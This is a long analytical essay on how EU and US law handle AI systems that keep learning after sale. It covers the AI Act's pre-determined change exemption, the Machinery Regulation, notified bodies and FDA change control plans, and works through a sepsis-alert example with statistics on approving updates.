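The five-year log is also poorly suited to machines that keep learning, because it covers uploaded versions and not the changes a robot makes to its own weights. The log could show a single version for five years while the robot's behaviour changed every week. Another clause requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification of its software or configuration. That would include learned weights if they count as software, but the clause sets no retention period. A careful manufacturer would save the weights at regular intervals anyway.

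It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving, because the regulation's 38 definitions do not include the term. Cristal Standards (2025), in a blog post aimed at industry, reads the phrase broadly, as covering most components built with machine learning, even if they stopped learning before sale. On that reading, a manufacturer would gain little from freezing its model, since it would still have to record safety decisions for a year and have an outside body assess the component. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists self-evolving safety components among the six categories that require such assessment. The text better fits a narrower reading that covers only machines that keep learning after sale, because the rules on risk assessment treat the evolution as something that happens over the machine's life, and the control rules mention a learning phase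 of the machine itself.

Until 2026, such a robot was also due to come under all of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A, which includes medical devices. Only a few of the Act's articles, mainly the classification rule and the final provisions, apply to products under Section B. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B because legislators feared overlaps between the Act and machinery law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

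The Commission has to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. These include the rules on logging and feedback loops, and the provider's duties on quality management, log retention, monitoring and incident reports. They do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep the logs they control, so a warehouse operator may have no equivalent duty. Until the new rules take effect, the robot's manufacturer has only the current Machinery Regulation to follow.

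### Aviation and medical devices

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, bases its approach on evidence gathered before approval. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning introduces "learning assurance", meaning planned steps to show that errors in a learning process "have been identified and corrected". A gated update can meet that standard because someone can check the new version before it flies. Software that adjusts itself in flight probably could not, since it would be used before anyone checked it. This limit follows from the definition and is not an explicit ban.

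The agency is cautious even about models that have stopped learning. It will at first keep machine learning out of the software whose failure would be most dangerous, and it restricts models trained on unlabelled data to still less critical software. It also asks for data recording to support continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A manufacturer can freeze a model trained this way like any other, so the addition does not by itself permit learning in service. None of this is binding yet. In a separate proposal, EASA has begun to turn the AI Act's high-risk requirements into detailed aviation specifications.

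The sepsis company needs a certificate from a notified body. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and its German counterpart published their joint position in a questionnaire, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024). The questionnaire explains that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that learn in the field. Notified bodies therefore do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep them operating safely within the scope of the validation in the technical documentation. They decide case by case. The questionnaire is not binding, and the associations left the AI Act's specific requirements to a later revision.

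A company could use this narrow exception for something simple. Suppose the sepsis software may move its alert threshold between 45 and 55 by itself, depending on how many alerts the staff can handle. The company can test all eleven whole-number settings before sale and show that each is safe. It cannot do the same for thousands of weights that may each take any value. The exception might therefore cover software that adjusts one setting unattended, but almost certainly not software that adjusts the whole model that way.

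Device law also requires repeatability. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that no learning system could comply if that meant identical outputs under identical conditions at any time. A more workable reading would apply the test to each version separately, so the March weights would have to give the March patient a score of 41 every time an engineer runs them. The company could show this for gated updates, provided it has kept the weights.

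Gated retraining also has some official support. The AI Act exempts pre-determined changes from a new assessment, and Hogan Lovells reports that two EU advisory groups, one for medical devices and one for AI, want notified bodies to apply this exemption to medical devices too. A company could then keep retraining without a new assessment each time, as long as it had specified the changes before the first sale.

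## Fixing the permitted changes in advance under the EU AI Act

The sepsis company wants a single conformity assessment to cover years of weekly retraining. The AI Act allows this if the changes are pre-determined. It is less clear how much the company has to specify, since nobody can predict how next year's patient data will change the model.

### The legal test

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The requirements include accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. An unforeseen change, such as a new colour for the alert button, may therefore not be a substantial modification.

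It is harder to say when retraining "affects" compliance. Schnurr describes the definition as direction-neutral, because a substantial modification might take a system out of the high-risk class. On that view, a version that catches more sepsis could be a substantial modification, as could one that catches less. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding 2022 handbook on EU product rules, is more lenient. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification creates a new product only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased, among other conditions. Recital 128, in the European Commission's online text, is stricter than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot override it.

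A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the system stays with the hospital that already uses it. AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, says that assessing a medical device in Spain has taken 6 to 12 months on average and can now take 18. The company would train another 26 to 78 weekly versions for each hospital while it waited. The *Blue Guide* says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect, but retraining can change every weight in a model, so the company would struggle to show that any aspect of the model's performance was unaffected.

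The second paragraph of Article 43(4), as enacted in 2024, contains an exemption for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It applies only if the provider pre-determined the changes to the system "and its performance" at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the assessment must also have covered those changes.

A system seems to count as continuing to learn even if a person approves each new version. Ferrario and Hatherley list periodic retraining alongside online learning under this exemption, and otherwise the law would treat checked updates more harshly than unchecked ones. However, the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting", which fits unattended updates better than ones a person must approve.

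Article 43(4) exempts documented changes of this kind, but it does not make every other learned change a substantial modification. A change that the provider foresaw or planned falls outside the definition in Article 3(23), whether or not the system learns. The company can use this definition as a fallback, but "foreseen" could mean anything from a tested procedure to a sentence saying that the model will improve.

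### What the company must write down, and when

Providers must write most of the documentation before the first sale. The main duties are in *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online text, and Article 13(3)(c) adds another for the instructions that go to the hospitals.

| When | What the company writes down | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | A detailed description of the pre-determined changes to the system and its performance | Annex IV(2)(f) |
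| Before the first sale | The technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes | Annex IV(2)(f) |
| Before the first sale | Test logs and reports, including on those changes, with dates and signatures | Annex IV(2)(g) |
| When the hospital receives the system | The pre-determined changes, in the instructions for use | Article 13(3)(c) |
| As versions go live | The version, its relation to earlier ones, and relevant changes | Annex IV(1)(a) and (6) |

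A plan that the company writes a month after the first sale is too late for the exemption. If the company later wants to permit another kind of change, such as retraining on data from outpatient clinics, it would presumably have to have the enlarged plan assessed again, unless the addition doesn't affect compliance.

The signed test reports are hard to produce in advance because the company cannot test a version that does not exist yet. It could instead test the retraining procedure on old records. With five years of records from a hospital, it could replay the weekly retraining and report how each of the 260 versions (5 × 52) would have performed. Williams and colleagues similarly replayed five years of emergency visits for their bed-demand model. Annex IV does not mention replays, so the company would need the notified body to accept the method. Old records also cannot show how the procedure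 would perform if the hospital bought a new laboratory analyser.

The plan should also cover trial runs. Developers often give some users a new version and compare its results with those of the old one. Schnurr notes that testing a system already on the market this way might count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a trial on a hundred patients could be a substantial modification even if the company then rejects the new version.

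A hospital can read in the instructions for use that the same readings may later produce different scores. But Article 13(3)(c) concerns changes the company planned before the sale, so it does not require the company to tell the hospital when a new version goes live.

AESIA's *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) treats Annex IV(2)(f) as a duty to document scheduled updates, whereas others read it as a duty to plan. For each update, the provider fills in a sheet with the date, the version, the reason, the changes made and the test results before and after. In the guideline's example, two large customers complain that a system for deciding on staff promotions is slow, so the provider rewrites parts of it to run calculations in parallel and records this on an update sheet.

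Such sheets are useful, but the example does not fit the provision. The provider made the change because customers complained after the sale, so it can hardly have determined the change at the initial assessment. The sheet belongs more naturally under Annex IV(6), which covers changes over the system's life. A company that followed only AESIA's template would have a record of its updates, but the exemption might not cover any of them.

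### Three readings of "pre-determined"

Suppose the sepsis software catches 80% of cases when it goes on sale. What would the company have had to fix in advance for next June's version to be exempt?

On the strictest reading, the provider must specify the exact change. It could do this for the alert threshold, whose settings it can test one by one, but not for weekly retraining, because the new weights depend on patients who have not arrived yet. Annex IV gives this reading some support, since it requires a "detailed description" of the changes and signed tests of them. But the exemption would then be nearly useless for systems that keep learning, because a provider that already knew exactly what its model would learn could build that into the first version.

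A second reading requires the company to specify the learning procedure. The plan would name the hospital records used for training, the training method, the weekly schedule, the tests and the person who approves a release. Every version the procedure produces is then exempt. If a faulty data feed in April caused the model to miss more sepsis cases, and the planned tests were too weak to catch the problem, the new version would still be exempt because the company had followed its plan. This reading also makes the words "and its performance" nearly redundant.

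On the third reading, the company specifies a range of performance. It might promise that every version will catch at least 75% of sepsis cases and raise false alerts for at most 10% of other patients. Any change that stays within those limits is exempt. This reading accounts for the words "and its performance", but it doesn't restrict how the company meets the limits. The company could add nurses' free-text notes as an input, or replace the whole model with one of a different design, as long as performance stayed within them.

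The three readings give different answers for the same software:

| Change after sale | Exact change | Procedure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining; share of cases caught rises to 82% | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Weekly retraining on faulty data; share falls to 70% | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Nurses' notes added as an input; share rises to 83% | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
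| Alert threshold moved from 50 to 45, a setting tested before sale | Exempt | Exempt if the procedure includes it | Exempt if false alerts stay under 10% |

(A change that is not exempt still has to affect compliance or the purpose before it becomes a substantial modification.)

None of these readings settles the case of the March patient, whose score rose from 41 to 57 by June. Under the procedure reading, her new score is a product of the plan. Under the range reading, it is only one part of an average. Suppose the March and June versions each caught 80 of the same 100 sepsis cases. The June version might have missed the same 20 patients as the March version, or 20 others. If it missed 20 others, the two versions disagree about 40 of the 100 patients, even though their performance figures are the same.

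Article 43(4) is probably best interpreted as requiring the provider to fix in advance both how the system learns and how far its results may move, because the article mentions changes to the system and to its performance. Ferrario and Hatherley seem to assume something similar, since they describe retraining as exempt when the provider defined the allowed updates and the expected performance shifts in advance. Schnurr likewise thinks online learning can be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed it, but only within the limits of the risk assessment. No court or authority seems to have ruled on the question.

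### A recruitment system and its updates

Schnurr tests the rules on a system that ranks job applicants. The think tank CERRE discussed drafts of the paper with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, and published it with support or input from technology companies. CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the contents, but they have an interest in the narrow definition of substantial modification that Schnurr recommends.

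A retailer buys the system, which has passed a conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to decide on promotions. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. This case is easy because the purpose, the data and the functions have all changed.

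Four variants change less:

- **All job roles.** The retailer uses the system for every vacancy, from shelf-stacker to regional manager, without changing the software. Schnurr finds it ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use, here recruitment. The wording of the definition points towards a substantial modification, since the assessed purpose named entry-level jobs. Accuracy limits would not help the retailer either, because the vendor tested them on applicants for shop work.
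- **Retraining on the last twelve months of applications.** This is the closest to the sepsis example. A plan that described the retraining would cover it on the procedure reading. On the range reading, the answer depends on what the vendor measured. If it set a limit only for overall accuracy, the ranking could get worse for older women and better for everyone else without leaving the range.
- **New scoring weights and a lower shortlist cut-off.** HR makes these changes through the vendor's own settings page. Nothing here is learning, so the exemption does not apply, but a vendor that supplies the controls can hardly say it did not foresee their use. It can also test the permitted settings before sale, which makes this the one variant where the exact-change reading is practical.
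- **A new language model underneath.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. According to Schnurr, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update or the exemption for learning covers it. The exemption seems a poor fit, because the system learned nothing from use. A vendor could write in advance that it will switch to newer models as they appear, but it would then be asking for approval of a model that nobody has built.

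The recruitment case also differs from the sepsis case in who checks the plan. For most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, as AESIA explains. The vendor thus writes the list of permitted changes and decides whether it is acceptable. An authority may disagree later, perhaps after several years of updates. The sepsis company must first convince a notified body, which can demand more tests or run its own. It can also ask for access to the trained model if other ways of checking conformity have failed.

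### Four linked systems in one hospital

In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's update makes another vendor's ward monitor perform worse, although no one could easily object to any of the modifications. Four vendors supply four separately assessed systems. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's estimate to set tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, so that nurses get fewer needless alarms. System D helps allocate beds and decide on discharges, based partly on C's output.

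The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients. The new version is more accurate for elderly people, and a plan declared in advance covers the update.

A hypothetical case shows how this can do harm. Suppose System A used to give an 80-year-old woman a 12% risk of serious complications. C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk, so it would raise an alarm if her pulse passed 110. The recalibrated A gives her 8%, which is closer to the truth, but C now raises no alarm until her pulse reaches 125. When it reaches 118 that night, no alarm sounds and nobody comes. C's maker had chosen its thresholds for a high-risk group that included many patients like her, and A's recalibration has moved them out of that group. D may also release her intensive-care bed sooner.

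The procedure and range readings of "pre-determined" would both exempt this update, because they apply only to changes in System A. The exact-change reading would probably not exempt it, since the new weights depend on patients who came after the plan, but the harm to System C would not affect that result. A better plan for A would also limit how far its outputs may shift, for example by capping the share of patients who move from one risk class to another. Annex IV(1)(b) already requires the provider to describe how its system interacts with other AI systems, so A's vendor should know that others may depend on its scores. C's vendor could protect itself by stating the range of inputs for which it validated its thresholds and having the software warn staff when A's scores leave that range. Neither precaution helps much unless A's vendor tells C's vendor that an update is coming, and Schnurr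 finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other.

### When a changed system is still the same system

A certificate applies to a particular system. If the law treated each retrained version as a new system, the sepsis company's certificate would expire every Monday. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act therefore contains an implicit rule for when a changed system still counts as the one that passed the assessment.

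They sort the changes that matter into seven types. A change of purpose or an unplanned change that affects compliance ends the system's identity, while pre-determined learning preserves it. The other four types are changes to software components, data, risk controls and human oversight arrangements, which could either end or preserve it, depending on their effects. For example, a new version of a software library might only speed up the sepsis score's calculation, or it might also handle missing blood tests differently and so change which patients trigger an alert.

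Under this rule, whether a retrained system counts as new depends partly on whether the company described the retraining in its initial assessment, and has little to do with how much the system changed. Suppose two companies sell identical sepsis software and retrain it on identical data, producing identical weights, but only the first described the retraining in advance. If the change affects compliance, only the second company has a new system. The original plan is therefore as important to an investigator as the weights, even years later.

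The same issue arises across the four hospitals, whose copies of the system start out identical but diverge from the first week. It seems reasonable to treat the copies as one system if the plan provides for local retraining and the limits apply at each hospital separately. If the limits applied only to an average across all four, one copy could become dangerous without being noticed.

General-purpose models follow a different rule. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions about the Act that it treats all versions one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as the same model, even if the provider adds a lot of further training and sells the result under a new name. It chose this rule for legal certainty, because it found it hard to say which modifications are big enough to matter.

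The two rules can give opposite results for one update. In Schnurr's fourth variant, the newer language model may come from the same pre-training run as the old one, which makes it the same model. The recruitment system built on it may still become a new system, because its accuracy has changed in a way the vendor did not foresee. The results differ because the high-risk rules concern a system's effects on applicants or patients, and a shared pre-training run is little evidence of those effects.

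### Broad plans and narrow plans

The requirement to fix changes in advance leads to a dilemma:

1. To be exempt, learned changes must fall under a description that the provider wrote before the first sale.
2. The provider cannot know at that time what the system will learn.
3. The description must therefore either be broad enough to cover changes that nobody has foreseen individually, or narrow enough to leave most of them out.
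4. If it is broad, almost any change passes, including versions very different from the one that the assessor examined.
5. If it is narrow, most useful learning needs a new assessment, which can take longer than the learning stays useful.
6. So the exemption either empties the assessment of meaning or forbids the learning it was supposed to allow.

Schnurr points out that providers make a strategic choice when they define the scope of the initial assessment, because the scope determines who has to reassess the system later. Companies have reason to prefer a broad plan, which takes more work at the start but saves them and their customers work afterwards.

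The fourth premise is the weakest. An assessor can approve limits without having seen every version that will stay within them, much as an engineer approves a lift for any load up to 600 kilograms. Ferrario and Hatherley offer a formal way to do this. They describe the system at time *t* by a list of measurements *m*(*t*), such as accuracy and robustness. A function *L* sorts each list into one of several levels, so the system's level at time *t* is *T*(*t*) = *L*(*m*(*t*)). In their toy example, accuracy is the only measurement, and the boundaries between the three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the system stays on the same level, but a further fall to 0.89 moves it down one level and requires somebody to act.

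They prefer steps to a smooth scale because small fluctuations near a transition point could otherwise set off repeated reviews. Because measurements are noisy, steps prevent this only while the system stays well away from a boundary. Suppose the sepsis software truly catches 80% of cases, the plan sets a floor of 75%, and the company checks each version against 100 new sepsis cases. By chance alone, the software will catch fewer than 75 of them about 9% of the time, which makes four or five false breaches a year at one hospital. A version that truly catches only 70% would pass about one time in six. The company could reduce both errors by using more cases, but a single hospital may take months to collect them. The plan should therefore state the number of test cases as well as the floor.

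Performance limits also protect only what somebody measures. If the recruitment vendor had tested only overall accuracy, its limits would not have covered older women. The lift comparison fails here too, because engineers know fairly well what makes a lift fall. With limits, it is harder to claim that a broad plan lets almost anything pass, but how much harder depends on what is measured, and a provider that assesses its own system also chooses the measurements.

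Periodic re-assessment addresses slow drift. If each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten permitted updates can take the software from 80% to 70%. The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the one that passed the original assessment. But patients, treatments and test cases change over the years, so meeting an old limit may no longer indicate the same performance. The periodic check on accumulated changes that Schnurr suggests would catch some of this. A full re-assessment every year is hardly realistic if each one takes 6 to 18 months. A shorter review might be realistic if it covered the year's test results, the rejected versions and the limits that came closest to being breached.

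The fifth premise can also be questioned, because a narrow plan can still allow some useful changes. The sepsis company might ask for permission only to rescale each hospital's scores once a month, so that a score of 50 means the same risk everywhere. Rescaling adjusts two numbers instead of thousands of weights, and the company could test the whole permitted range before sale. It would give up some accuracy and would need to measure how much. The FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices also list specific modifications.

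These replies weaken the dilemma but do not remove it. A plan with a fixed procedure, limits for each hospital and patient group, and a regular review allows useful learning and still gives the assessor something definite to approve. But it cannot cover failures that nobody thought to measure. A locked model can also fail in unexpected ways, but it does not develop new ones by updating itself.

### The missing guidelines

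The Commission could settle much of this. *Article 96*, in the European Commission's online text, requires it to write guidelines on how to apply the rules on substantial modification, but it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, even as a draft. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk.

The only statement on this so far is a short one in the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission states that the evolution of an AI system has, in principle, no legal implications, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments in their risk management and that a substantial modification may require a new assessment. This confirms that learning is lawful but does not specify how precisely a provider has to describe it in advance.

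Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count, and sort changes by where they occur, whether in the model, the system around it, the safeguards or the organisation that uses it. One precedent is existing EU guidance on medical device software, which has examples of both kinds of change and a decision flowchart. Schnurr's other precedent is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. It includes a test of whether a software update brings risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, such as a new way for attackers to get in.

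These lists would help with the recruitment variants, but less with weekly retraining, where the type of change is always the same and only the result differs. For weekly retraining, the guidelines would have to specify whether a provider must fix the change, the procedure or the range in advance, and how much evidence an assessor should demand. Schnurr's recommendation to keep routine updates outside the definition is reasonable for updates with tested limits, but applying it to anything a company calls routine would bring back the problem of the broad plan.

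Article 96 sets no deadline for the guidelines on substantial modification, so providers of Annex III systems may have to write their plans for December 2027 without them. It does set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety laws.

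## Writing a change control plan for an adaptive medical device

If the sepsis company also sells its software in the United States, it can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The AI Act's exemption for pre-determined changes is based on a similar idea, but the FDA has published far more detail on what a maker should write down.

### The American statute

Congress created the legal basis for change control plans in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under this section, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness needs no new submission if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared.

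The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the company cannot sell a weak model on the promise that retraining will fix it. The FDA may also attach conditions to a plan, such as a minimum performance level for changed versions or a requirement to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Section 515C also affects later products. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. In 2024, 159 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised took this route (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). Only the version that the FDA cleared before any planned changes can serve as a predicate. A competitor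 would therefore have to compare its product with the sepsis company's original software, even if every hospital had moved to a retrained version. A changed version becomes eligible only after the FDA clears it in a new submission. The company therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep good records of the original.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain. The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance, issued in August of that year, keeps the same three parts:

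- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker does not follow its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

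### Which changes a plan can cover

The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The standard change is retraining on new data of the same kind. A plan may also allow new sources of the same input, such as another brand of monitor, or occasionally a new input, such as the patient's age. It may allow the maker to extend the device's claims to a subgroup within the original patient population once there is enough data on that subgroup.

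A plan cannot include changes to the device's intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use (the patients and conditions the device is for) too difficult to judge in advance. The sepsis company could therefore plan to retrain on vital signs and laboratory results. Adding nurses' free-text notes would probably not be allowed, because it is a much bigger change than adding a patient's age.

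One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the sepsis software. A monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's. After one retraining, the maker notices that the model can also predict instability. The maker needs a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The example does not make clear whether the maker could release the retrained model without advertising that ability. A sepsis model that began to raise its alerts several hours earlier would pose the same problem.

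The description should state whether a person or the software puts each change into effect. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, including continuous learning, which European notified bodies normally refuse to certify. The FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for such changes and discuss them with the agency before applying. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this individual advice could differ from one maker to another and might deter some companies.

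A maker can also plan different changes for different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the sites concerned. The sepsis company could use this option for its four diverging copies if it explained why they need to differ, for instance because the hospitals use different laboratory equipment.

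### The modification protocol and the impact assessment

For each planned change, the protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and the update itself. The maker has to keep training data, tuning data (for choosing between a few candidate models) and test data (for measuring the final result) separate from one another. Developers should not have access to the test data while they work on the model.

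The FDA also advises that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. This advice suits a model sold unchanged everywhere better than a copy that has adapted to one hospital. Such a copy may do badly elsewhere, like the retrained X-ray models that Wu and colleagues tested, and that may not matter. The company would have to justify testing each copy on later patients from the same hospital.

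The maker specifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and what triggers it, such as a date, a certain amount of new data or a shift in the incoming data. In the evaluation section, the maker then sets the measurements, pass marks and statistical tests. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

In the update section, the maker explains how the new version will reach users, what it will tell them and how the labelling will change. Labelling here includes the instructions and performance information that come with the device, and should describe the version in use at each site. The FDA also asks whether the maker will have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

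The impact assessment covers each change on its own and then how the changes affect one another. Suppose the sepsis plan allows retraining and lets the software adjust its alert threshold. Retraining might lower the scores of some sick patients from 58 to 53. If the software has meanwhile raised the threshold from 50 to 55 because the staff are overloaded, these patients no longer trigger an alert, although they would have after either change alone.

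### When a version fails its tests

The plan should commit the maker to recording any failure it cannot resolve and to leaving out the change involved. The word "unresolvable" was not in the earlier draft guidance, as Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*. If the maker investigates and finds that the cause is unrelated to the specific contents of the plan, it may run the test again.

Repeating a failed test is reasonable if, say, a laboratory mislabelled the samples. But allowing a retest also gives a company with a deadline a reason to look for an outside cause for the failure. A version so poor that it has only a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests (1 − 0.95²). The company should therefore keep the results of both tests and a record of the investigation that justified the second.

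Sometimes the maker cannot run the planned test. In a variant of the ventilator example, the company has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing each patient's true condition). It then needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. This could easily happen with sepsis. Medical societies revised its definition in 2016, and if they did so again, the company's tests would no longer match its plan.

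### Small losses that add up

A series of permitted updates can slowly make a device worse. Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can occur when they test each new drug against the previous one and accept it if it is not much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applied the idea to medical AI.

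Under one approach, a new version is acceptable if it is better than the reference version on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of sepsis cases, and the margin is two percentage points. The first update catches 88% but raises slightly fewer false alarms, so it passes. The second catches 86% and again raises fewer false alarms. If the company always compares each update with the previous version, eight such updates can take the system from 90% to 74% (90 − 8 × 2) without breaking the rule.

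Comparing each update with the original version prevents this, because any version that truly catches less than 88% is unacceptable. But if one update raises the share to 95%, the next can drop to 88% and still be acceptable. Feng and colleagues point out that comparison with the current version does more to encourage improvement over time. The FDA's advice to compare with both makes sense, because sensitivity can then fall by no more than two points at a time and never below 88%. Several updates in a row could still erase an earlier gain. To protect that gain, the company could adopt the improved version as its new reference after confirming the improvement on fresh cases.

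In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval rules that set no limit on errors over the whole series of tests. They let the simulated manufacturer propose any change, including harmful ones. They justify this by noting that companies have changed products for purely commercial reasons, for example because competitors struggle to compare themselves with a benchmark that keeps changing.

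### The statistics of repeated testing

The example so far doesn't account for bad versions that pass by chance. Suppose a version that is two points worse than the reference has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tested 52 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. With 12 tests a year, the chance would still be 46%.

This is a worst case, since most retrained versions will not be that bad. Smaller losses, however, pass more easily. The number of patients in the test determines how easily, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how many the company needs:

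*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d* / *m*²

Here *n* is the number of sepsis cases, *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of those cases on which the two versions disagree. The value *z*₁ depends on the highest acceptable chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance. The value *z*₂ depends on the desired chance of passing an equally good version, and is 0.842 for an 80% chance. If the versions disagree on 6% of sepsis cases and the margin is two percentage points, the company needs about 930 cases (2.487² × 0.06 / 0.02²).

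In a test of that size, a version whose true sensitivity is one point lower passes about one time in three. A company that tested twelve such versions a year, each against its predecessor, would approve about four and lose about four points of sensitivity. This is probably a more realistic example of bio-creep than eight losses of exactly two points.

Under the formula, the company also needs more cases when a new version changes more interpretations. If two versions disagreed on 40% of sepsis cases, the company would need about 6,200 cases to show that the new one was not worse, even if both caught the same number.

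The simplest protection is to set a yearly limit on errors and divide it among the tests. With 12 tests and a total limit of 5%, each bad version may have only a 0.42% chance of passing, which raises the number of cases needed from 930 to about 1,800. A hospital that can set aside 100 confirmed cases a week for testing would need 18 weeks to collect them, too long for monthly updates that each require a fresh set of test cases.

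Feng and colleagues propose more efficient methods. In alpha-investing, the company starts with an allowance for errors. Each test uses up part of it, and each version that passes restores some. They combine this with group-sequential testing, which lets the company check results at planned points while cases are still coming in, and gate-keeping, in which it runs tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. In their simulations, the combined methods controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates that simpler rules would have approved.

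These guarantees assume that the patients stay the same, which is rarely true in a hospital. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that still limit errors when the patient population shifts. As a precaution, the company can run the original and new versions on the same recent patients. A change in the patients then affects both results, so the company does not mistake an easier group of patients for a better model. This comparison requires keeping a working copy of the original version, because a report of its old test scores is not enough.

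### A draft plan for the sepsis software

In the draft below, the software catches 80% of sepsis cases when it goes on sale. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would have to derive its own by analyzing the harm that missed cases and false alerts can do.

| Part of the plan | Draft |
|---|---|
| Change 1 | Retrain each hospital's copy every three months on that hospital's records, with the same inputs and model design. A named person approves each release. |
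| Change 2 | Let the software move its alert threshold between 45 and 55, depending on how many alerts staff can handle. |
| Not covered | New inputs, a different model design, use in children, any claim to predict sepsis earlier |
| Test data | 100 confirmed sepsis cases a week from the same hospital, plus patients without sepsis; developers see none of them before the test |
| Sensitivity | Statistical evidence that the new version is less than 2 points worse than the original, and less than 2 points worse than the previous version |
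| False alerts | At most 10% of patients without sepsis |
| Patient groups | At least 75% of cases caught among men, among women and in each of three age bands |
| Limit on errors | A 1.25% chance per test that a version 2 points worse passes, so at most 5% a year at each hospital |
| Failed version | Keep the old version running, save the failed one with its results, investigate the cause |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version if the share of cases caught falls below 75% over four weeks |

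The plan changes retraining from weekly to quarterly because the tests require three months of data, or about 1,300 sepsis cases at each hospital. Under the stricter error limit, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one would pass a single sensitivity comparison about three times in four, and somewhat less often once it also has to pass the other tests. Sometimes rejecting a good version is acceptable if the old one still works well, but it is a serious problem if the hospital has just changed its laboratory equipment and the old version is failing.

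The limit on false alerts prevents the company from raising sensitivity by adding needless alarms. In the AEGIS experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, one retrained version raised sensitivity to 82.4%, up from 72.3% for the original. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who correctly get no alert, fell from 93.3% to 85.6%, so the share who got false alerts rose from 6.7% to 14.4%. The version still passed the gate because the minimum specificity was only 60%. The team calls its thresholds illustrative, but a loose limit on one measure can let through a change that nurses would notice within a day.

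The two planned changes interact, so the company should test each version at both ends of the threshold range. The software misses the most cases at a threshold of 55 and raises the most false alerts at 45.

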